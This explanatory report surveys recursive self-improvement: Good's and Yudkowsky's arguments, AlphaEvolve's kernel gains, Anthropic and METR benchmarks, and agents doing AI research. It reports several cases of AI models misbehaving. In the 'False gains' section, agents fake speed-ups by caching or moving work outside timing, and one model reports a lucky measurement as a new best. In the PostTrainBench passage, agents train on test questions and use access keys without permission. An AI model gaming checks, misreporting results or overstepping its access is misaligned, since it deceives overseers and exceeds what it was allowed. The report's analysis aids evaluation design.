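# AI-driven improvement of AI software and hardware, and whether alignment can keep pace

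## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The idea dates from around 1960, and for decades it was a thought experiment about machines nobody could build. By 2026, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were using their own models to write and debug software for the models that would replace them. Calling this process "recursive" does not settle three separate questions: how much it speeds up progress, whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups, and whether people can still ensure that the resulting systems do what people intend.

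### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text and code, and the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). A training program measures the error, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very good at following instructions.

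In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. It therefore ran training sessions in which a simulated user made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

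The next stage is evaluation. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tested it on tasks that ranged from troubleshooting laboratory protocols to breaking into emulated computer networks. Two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, also tested it. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a release needs. In deployment, the model serves users, usually inside what *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls a harness. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and surrounding code that turn a model into an agent, a system that can act, look at the result and act again.

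All of this requires chips and kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy operations such as matrix multiplication on those chips. A faster kernel gets more training out of the same chip. The work also requires data, researchers and a great many experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

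The experiments mostly improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that less training computation is needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. It fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. An AI system that speeds up a kernel, generates training data or runs an experiment contributes to its successors, which is enough to count as RSI in the loosest sense.

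### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. A benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they score close to the maximum, which in practice is often below 100% because some of the questions or answers contain errors.

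A single benchmark therefore cannot track progress for long. The research institute Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this problem. Epoch gathers many models' scores on many benchmarks and fits a statistical model in which each score depends on the gap between the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This puts two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks, provided that enough other models link the tests. The unit is arbitrary, so differences between ECI scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, whose scores are not interchangeable with ECI scores.

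Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own calculations but warn that it has flaws, as does its main rival, the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time). A general index poses a particular difficulty for RSI because it blends skill at improving AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capability, with the "broad" capability that matters to the rest of the economy. Narrow capability drives the loop and could rise much faster than broad capability.

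Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and being able to tell that it does. The overwritten edits are a small example of both. The model could code well but did something its users did not want, so OpenAI trained against the behaviour and built a new test to see whether the training had worked. OpenAI could do this because someone had noticed the problem. If capability grows faster than developers' ability to find and fix such problems, an alignment gap opens, meaning that people have less assurance about a system than they need.

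### Good's argument and the premise it lacks

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962), who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea of an explosion before there was any system to apply it to. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, and one with the infant Newton's potential would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then undergo an "explosive" development, by which he meant one far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with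 machines that were merely very useful, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

His better-known version appeared in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

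Good's argument supports the claim that the machine could design better machines, if better machines are possible, but not that an explosion would follow. Suppose a machine of intelligence 100, on some scale, designs one of 110, which designs one of 115, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. To get an explosion, Good must also assume that each improvement makes the machines enough better at finding the next one to offset its greater difficulty.

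The philosopher David Chalmers called that premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The thesis fails in the example above, where a designer better by 10 produces a design better by only 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote instead of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He had already popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument, and Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that he coined the term.

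Yudkowsky illustrates recursive self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, whose behavior depended on k, the average number of further fissions that one fission sets off. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. He then sets out three positions on what the corresponding number would be for an AI that works on itself.

- With k below one there is a fizzle. Many problems in computer science take exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so an effort w returns something like log(w). An effort of a million units returns about 14; add those 14 to the million, start again, and the return is the same to four decimal places.
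- With k slightly above one, AI adds to growth of a familiar kind. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, it has grown roughly exponentially, and silicon need not change that.
- With k far above one there is an explosion. Humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, and an AI could. Evolution, moreover, did not need exponentially longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had needed for the step before.

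Yudkowsky himself called the point about evolution, in that form, incredibly oversimplified, and conceded that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate k as Enrico Fermi had done for uranium. Fermi's reactor also shows that the speed of a loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the loop's strength. The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve its own software quickly is therefore in a different position from one that must wait for a new chip factory.

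### Four notions under one name

People use "RSI" to mean at least four different things, so Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term and define the parts separately. In the table below, "AI-assisted research" means the ordinary feedback loop in their scheme, and "automated research" corresponds to what they call R&D automatability.

| Notion | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
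| AI-assisted research | AI outputs go back in as inputs to making the next AI | How strong the effect is; most technologies have some such loop |
| Automated research | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers | Whether anyone uses it that way, given regulation and slow adoption; whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips | How long the acceleration lasts |
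| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | What physical limit stops the process in practice |

Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. An AI could do all of the research and still slow down because of diminishing returns. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of human researchers fixed but does not require it to be zero, so a laboratory full of people could be inside an accelerating loop if AI made them productive enough. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, "enough" means that the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds one.

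"Infinity in finite time" literally describes a kind of growth curve. In a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined that chip designers were programs running on the chips they designed. If computing speed doubles after eighteen months, the designers then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half for the one after. The intervals add up to three years, by which time the speed would have doubled infinitely often. Yudkowsky pointed out that physics does not allow this, so growth would have to slow at some point. The economists' definition is therefore stricter than Good's, which required only unprecedented speed.

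In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They place it at the end of a sequence that starts with people writing all the code and moves through chatbots that supply snippets, agents that edit whole files, and agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. This last stage, "closing the loop", had not arrived by June 2026, and they did not regard it as inevitable. By the loosest definition, however, some recursive self-improvement had been happening for years. Anthropic's definition requires full automation but no particular speed. Favaro and Clark expect that the pace would depend on the availability of computing power or the rate at which AI finds efficiencies.

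Researchers often use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that had built and tested an improvement loop, and 90 of them called their own system RSI. The sample came from a search for that phrase, so the share is weak evidence about AI research at large, but the studies show that researchers apply the term to many different loops.

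Roman Yampolskiy's older classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, draws finer distinctions. In self-modification, a system alters its own code without necessarily getting better. In weak RSI, it improves its performance within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns. In strong RSI, it improves its ability to improve. According to the 2026 paper, no deployed system had convincingly achieved strong RSI.

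Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, sort systems by what improves and by how far humans are out of the loop. The improvement may be in any of four things: the system's behaviour in deployment, its weights through training, the evaluator that defines what counts as better, or the research process itself. A person may review every change, only audit results while evaluation is automatic, or be absent. Nearly all the papers concern what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed outside standard. Open-ended RSI would also rewrite the standard. The survey covers frontier laboratories' work only where they publish it, so the most advanced practice may be missing.

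### Three cases

**A compiler that compiles itself.** A compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler makes those instructions run fast. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code and produce a faster version of itself, without human approval. But this gain happens only once, because the faster version produces the same instructions from the same source, only sooner. Yudkowsky compared this to a man who buys a single bond and spends the interest. Compound growth would require him to keep reinvesting the interest.

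Yudkowsky proposed telling the two situations apart by improving the tool, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the rate of improvement rises. Cunningham and colleagues later put a similar criterion into equations. Applying the test to Intel's engineers, who design chips using computers, Yudkowsky guessed that machines ten years older or newer would change an eighteen-month doubling time by about a month. A reader objected in the comments that nobody could simulate modern chips on old hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that clusters of old machines would do. Neither had data from Intel. Another comment made the more lasting point that growth factors can reinforce each other in a loop without the growth accelerating.

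**A model trained on its own outputs.** The developer has a model write many solutions to problems, such as programming tasks, keeps those that pass a check, and trains the model on them. The improved model writes better solutions for the next round, so the gain can repeat, unlike the compiler's. Chen and colleagues find that such training works where a program can verify the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot. They also cite an influential negative result on a related technique: language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying can make their answers worse. A model that trains against a fixed check is an example of weak RSI in Yampolskiy's sense. It would move towards the strong kind if it also improved the check, but someone would then have to determine whether the new check was better.

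OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) presented the company's new coding model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The examples it gave are more modest than that phrase suggests, and OpenAI's staff directed the work in all of them. Early versions of the model helped the team debug the training of later ones, manage deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes, and engineers used it to find bugs in the harness.

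In its system card of the same day, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which corresponds to a capable mid-career research engineer. The model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a test of reproducing code changes from a large internal repository, and slightly worse on a set of 20 real problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day.

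The two documents are compatible, since a tool can save a research team a lot of time without being able to replace any of its members. The case is an example of AI-assisted research, in which people remain in the loop and AI improves the research process. It is not RSI by Anthropic's definition. Whether it was part of a self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much sooner the model was ready because of Codex, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

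## How AI speeds up the code that trains AI

The time AI saves is hard to measure when people and AI work on a project together. It is easier to measure when the AI's task is to make an existing program run faster, because developers can test whether the new version still gives the right answers and time how much faster it runs. Kernels are well suited to this kind of measurement, and by 2025 Google was using AI to speed up kernels used to train its own models.

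### What a kernel does

Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. To multiply two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, a chip performs about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, and each number in the two matrices takes part in 4,096 of them. The chip's arithmetic units are very fast, but they can only work on numbers in a small nearby memory, and matrices this large do not fit in it. A kernel therefore cuts the matrices into tiles, loads a few tiles, does all the arithmetic it can with them and then loads the next few. Small tiles make the kernel fetch the same numbers many times while the arithmetic units wait, but large tiles may not leave enough memory for anything else.

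The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations that come before and after the multiplication. Engineers can have a program try many sizes, but they must repeat the search whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research. They can also write a rule that picks a size for any shape, which takes months of expert work. The effort is worthwhile because a training run executes the same kernels repeatedly on thousands of chips.

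Language models make mistakes, and in most work someone has to find them. A bad kernel does little harm because it fails the test and the search continues, so a system can try thousands of bad kernels to find one good one.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that Google DeepMind built to search for better programs. An engineer supplies a starting program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

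1. A controller draws an earlier program from a database, together with a few others that may serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt with their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model proposes a change, in the form of a block of old code and the new code that should replace it.
4. The controller applies the change and compiles the result.
5. The evaluator tests whether the new program is correct and measures how fast it runs. Cheap tests come first, so that a broken program wastes little computing time.
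6. If the program is promising, the database stores it with its scores, and the next round can build on it.

The database also keeps some programs that differ a lot from the current best, because an approach that starts out slower may end up faster. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version for encryption code in which only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database.

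Programmers had used evolutionary search for decades, but they had to write by hand the rules for changing a program. AlphaEvolve uses two language models to make the changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many proposals quickly, while Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, compared with millions for DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch, so an engineer can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate.

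Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed one at a time, on the problem of finding ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. It did worse when it used only a small language model, and when every proposal started from the original program. A better model therefore improves AlphaEvolve, at least on this problem. This could create a loop in which AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of models that then improve AlphaEvolve.

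Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), described how Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to generate, compile and check kernels for the machine's AMD chips. It also quoted the payments company Klarna, which said it had doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Klarna's claim is a testimonial on a page that sells the product, and it does not indicate how well Klarna's engineers had already tuned the pipeline.

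### What Google gained

Google's engineers collected the matrix shapes that users of an important Gemini training kernel needed. AlphaEvolve used half of them to search for a better tiling rule, and the engineers tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Novikov and colleagues report that this shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The change could not make the answers wrong because it affected only how the kernel cut up the matrices, not the arithmetic. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first such improvement in 56 years, but this did not contribute to the faster training.

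The distance between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, training that used to take one unit of time now takes

1 − *f* + *f*/*s*.

With a kernel speedup of *s* = 1.23 and a new training time of 0.99 times the original, the kernel's original share of training time is *f* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5%. The 1% reduction is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. If the share is 5%, even an infinitely fast kernel would shorten training by only 5%.

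A 1% gain is small by the standards of the field. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2.5-fold yearly improvement as a simple measure of algorithmic progress, which is equivalent to 1% about every four days. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because the 1% is a one-time gain and the time is saved again whenever Google needs to tune a new chip or kernel. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments.

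AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take on more jobs, even if half its processor is idle, and the idle half is then stranded. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the machines that could take a given job. If the job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

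−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms penalise imbalance. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of each resource, and −5.25 if it would take 80% of the processor and 20% of the memory. The scheduler therefore chooses the first machine, where the job uses both resources evenly. After testing the formula in a simulator, Google deployed it across its whole fleet, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of all computing resources. Some of that computing power presumably goes to training and experiments.

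In a third project, AlphaEvolve made a kernel for attention, the core operation of a language model, 32% faster. That kernel runs when the model serves users, not during training. In a fourth, it simplified a circuit on one of Google's AI chips. All these figures come from Google's tests on its own systems, though it confirmed the simulator's result for the scheduling formula with measurements in live data centres. By the definitions in the previous section, the training kernel is a real case of a model helping to train its successors, but a 1% saving speeds up the loop very little.

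### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic reports much larger speedups. Each time it releases a model, the company gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The company's system card for Mythos Preview also gives results for two models in between, 16.5 times as fast for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

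If the original code took 100 minutes, the human version would take 25 and the four models' versions about 33, 6, 3 and 2. The last large increases in speedup save very little of the original running time, but a developer who runs the code constantly could still do about 50% more runs in the same time when the speedup rises from 34 to 52 times.

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. That probably explains most of the difference between Anthropic's 52-fold gain and Google's 23%, because AlphaEvolve started from a rule that experts had already tuned for production. The human comparison is also limited, since it covers less than a day's work and doesn't show how far a person would have got in several weeks. The comparison between models is more useful because they all worked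 on the same code and faced the same checks, and it shows a very large improvement within a year.

The task also specifies what to improve and how to score it. Anthropic judged whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold for automated research mainly by its staff's daily experience with the model, and did not use these scores. In their experience, the model did not seem close to being able to replace them.

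### Kernels inside a working system

Most public benchmarks for kernel writing follow KernelBench (2025), a set of 250 problems. For each problem, a model writes a kernel, and the benchmark compares the kernel's speed with that of PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs. These benchmarks run each kernel by itself. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how kernels work together in a real model.

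The researchers took 47 AI models, including language models and systems that detect objects in images or predict protein structures, and broke them into 337 tasks at three levels: single operations, fused groups of operations, and whole layers. They then had five AI agents optimise all the tasks that occur in 11 of the models. Two of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are general coding agents. KDA and AKO are harnesses used for successful entries in a kernel-writing contest, and Dr. Kernel is a model trained specifically to write kernels. The researchers compared the agents' kernels with ones that human experts had written for production software.

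| Agent | Speed of layers tested alone (production = 1) | Speed of whole models (production = 1) | Models that ran correctly with all the new kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48 | 1.15 | 1 of 11 |
| Claude Code | 4.74 | 1.09 | 2 of 11 |
| KDA | 3.05 | 1.13 | 4 of 11 |
| Codex | 2.92 | 0.96 | 1 of 11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2 of 11 |

The whole-model speeds exclude kernels that Oliaro and colleagues removed because they crashed a model or corrupted its output. When the researchers had the agents build the larger kernels on top of the smaller ones the agents had already finished, the best result rose to 1.25. For serving language models, the agents' kernels stayed within 6% of the production kernels.

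The gains shrank partly because of Amdahl's law. They were largest in models that spent most of their running time in the rewritten kernels, such as an object-detection model that ran up to 2.2 times as fast. They also shrank because many kernels conflicted with the software that compiles the whole model, or crashed on input sizes absent from the isolated test. Of the layers that had outperformed the production code in isolation, 37% gave wrong results when they ran on top of the same agent's smaller kernels.

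KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds a planning and review procedure. Its kernels were slower in isolation, but all 11 models worked once the faulty kernels were removed, compared with 6 for Claude Code. So the procedure around a model can matter as much as the model's skill at writing fast code. *FastKernels* measures models in use, not in training, and on one type of NVIDIA chip, so it does not contradict Google's 1% figure. But it suggests that a kernel's speed-up in an isolated test is a poor guide to what a developer will gain.

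### False gains

A search that tries thousands of programs will find ways to score well that its designers did not intend, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) at first reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times on one kernel. The kernel calculated the answer once and returned a stored copy each time the benchmark ran it again, which passed the correctness check. The researchers then added explicit rules against such tricks to every agent's initial prompt. They did not review or edit the kernel code, so they relied heavily on the evaluation.

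Mythos Preview did something similar in the training-code task. It noticed that the program called one function outside the timed section, and it moved the real computation into that function so that the timed section only looked up the result. Anthropic had not seen this in earlier models. It excluded such runs from the scores, and people checked the best runs by hand. In another case, a user had asked the model to optimise some code, and it finished by running about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. Its notes read "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement." The model recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. The difference is just over 1%, about the same as the saving Google reported for Gemini's training, so measuring gains of that size requires ruling out luck.

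Benchmark designers have blocked several of these ways of cheating by changing the test, which is more reliable than asking the agent not to cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives the kernel new random inputs in repeated correctness trials and clears the chip's cache before every timed run, so that stored results are useless. It also has a language model check the code for tricks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) measures peak memory use and adds hidden tests with four different kinds of input, which catch kernels that work only on the numbers in the visible test. It also lets PyTorch, the baseline, use a faster number format that NVIDIA chips support, because otherwise a generated kernel could win merely because the benchmark had slowed PyTorch down.

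Another check is to compare a kernel's measured time with the minimum time the hardware allows. A kernel cannot finish before the chip has performed the necessary operations and moved the necessary data. If a task needs a trillion operations and the chip can do a thousand trillion a second, the kernel needs at least a millisecond. A measured time of a fifth of a millisecond would mean that the kernel skipped some work or that the clock was wrong. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this limit both to catch cheating and to identify which kernels still have room to improve.

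Any fixed set of checks will probably need revising. *KernelBench-Verified* gives each model a single attempt and warns that, over several attempts, a model that learned which hidden tests it had failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the fault. Systems like AlphaEvolve rely on this kind of repeated feedback, so their evaluators need more protection than a single-attempt benchmark does.

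### Ceilings and growth spurts

The physical limit also caps how much legitimate optimisation can speed up a kernel. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's peak can at most double in speed. If the Gemini kernel ran at 50% of peak after AlphaEvolve's improvement, a perfect version would shorten training by only about another 2%.

Cunningham and colleagues use such ceilings, together with the logic of Amdahl's law, to explain how AI progress could come in "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model requires two processes and that AI can improve only one of them. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the efficiency of the two, and *A* the efficiency of the whole. If their computing costs add up, then

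1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If two processes each use 50 units of resources at first, and AI repeatedly halves what the second one uses, the total falls from 100 to 75, 62.5 and then 56.25, but it can never fall below 50. A 1% improvement in the second process initially makes the whole 0.5% more efficient, but only 0.11% after three halvings. The effect is proportional to the second process's current share of total resource use, which is the *f* in Amdahl's law.

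While the share is large, the feedback can be strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. As the share shrinks, the feedback weakens and the spurt stalls, because the process that AI does not improve limits further progress. The spurt can resume if AI learns to improve that process too. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others, which makes temporary spurts likely too.

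The same pattern can appear in an organisation. When Anthropic's engineers began producing much more code with Claude's help, human review became a new bottleneck.

Some components have a lot of room for improvement. A faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, but a better learning method can reach the same capability with far fewer operations, and some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Better learning methods are harder to verify than faster kernels, however. A developer can time a kernel in moments, but has to train models, possibly large ones, to find out whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making models run faster, and less in designing architectures.

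## How much of AI research AI can do

Speeding up a kernel is a small part of AI research, and it is unusually easy to automate because an engineer has already chosen the goal and written the test. Researchers must also decide which questions are worth asking, design experiments and work out what the results mean. By 2026, AI agents did much of the practical work, but people still made most of the decisions.

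### One research cycle

Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at mathematics. It chooses a question, such as whether harder practice problems would help. It then designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides whether to include the change in the next model.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Counting output probably understates planning, since a one-sentence decision can redirect a project and lead to thousands of lines of code.

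The design step often concerns post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into a useful assistant. Researchers select or generate training data and build reinforcement-learning environments, which combine tasks with a way to score attempts at them. Agents now do parts of this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes DataMaster, which explores different ways of preparing data and records what worked, and ANDES, which generates artificial data and uses diagnostic reports to decide what to generate next. RSI-Dojo itself produces post-training tasks that a computer can run and score. Records of agents working on those tasks can then be used to train better agents.

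Agents write most of the code at some companies, and they also run experiments. *Athanor* (2026) reports a four-day campaign of post-training research in which only 26 of the agents' 500 computing jobs failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

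Models were less reliable at interpreting results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts work on the same research problems. The best experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

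### Tests with a fixed score

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR (2026) noted that by then the leaderboard credited four recent records to AI agents.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) uses the contest to compare agents with people at equal cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person would with the same money. The agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. At $150 an hour, a 1%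 improvement costs about $2,500. An agent with a horizon of $3,300 therefore matches a person up to an improvement of about 1.3% (3,300/2,500).

METR ran six models for up to five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 for running costs and experiments. When METR re-ran the resulting programs many times, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

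The contest's maintainer considered roughly 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to adopt, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, largely by changing a few settings. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its training logs.

Running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if it outperforms a person for the first $1,000. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon runs out of apples, and a second run finds few new ones, while a person can continue higher up. METR's earlier RE-Bench test showed a similar pattern. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported in 2025 that models did better than people for the first two hours and then fell behind.

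The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The size of the improvement is more certain than the horizon, because METR measured it directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already out or about to be. METR also measured only agents working alone, although a person helped by an agent may do better than either would alone. Other groups report stronger results. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the AI company Prime Intellect found that agents beat its human baseline at optimising a model of this size. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of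 the contest restricted to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can carry out post-training, a whole stage of model development. An agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and must find data, choose a training method and raise the model's score. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), the test combines four base models with seven benchmarks, which cover subjects including mathematics, coding and health. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for models post-trained by leading developers.

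Those developers were not limited to ten hours on one chip, but they had to make models that could handle any request. An agent that needs to improve only one skill can sometimes beat them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, more than the official version.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, by downloading a finished model instead of training one, or by finding access keys and using them without permission. The 23.2% figure dates from March 2026, and several groups have since improved on the original agents by giving their agents a more structured procedure. Part of the gain from one such system, AutoTrainess, comes from human expertise in training models, which is built into its interface.

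### Research without a fixed score

Agents in these tests always have a score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one, giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers so that they could not look up the answers. The team asked researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, to review the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

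One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differed from its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing credits for experiments. It did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

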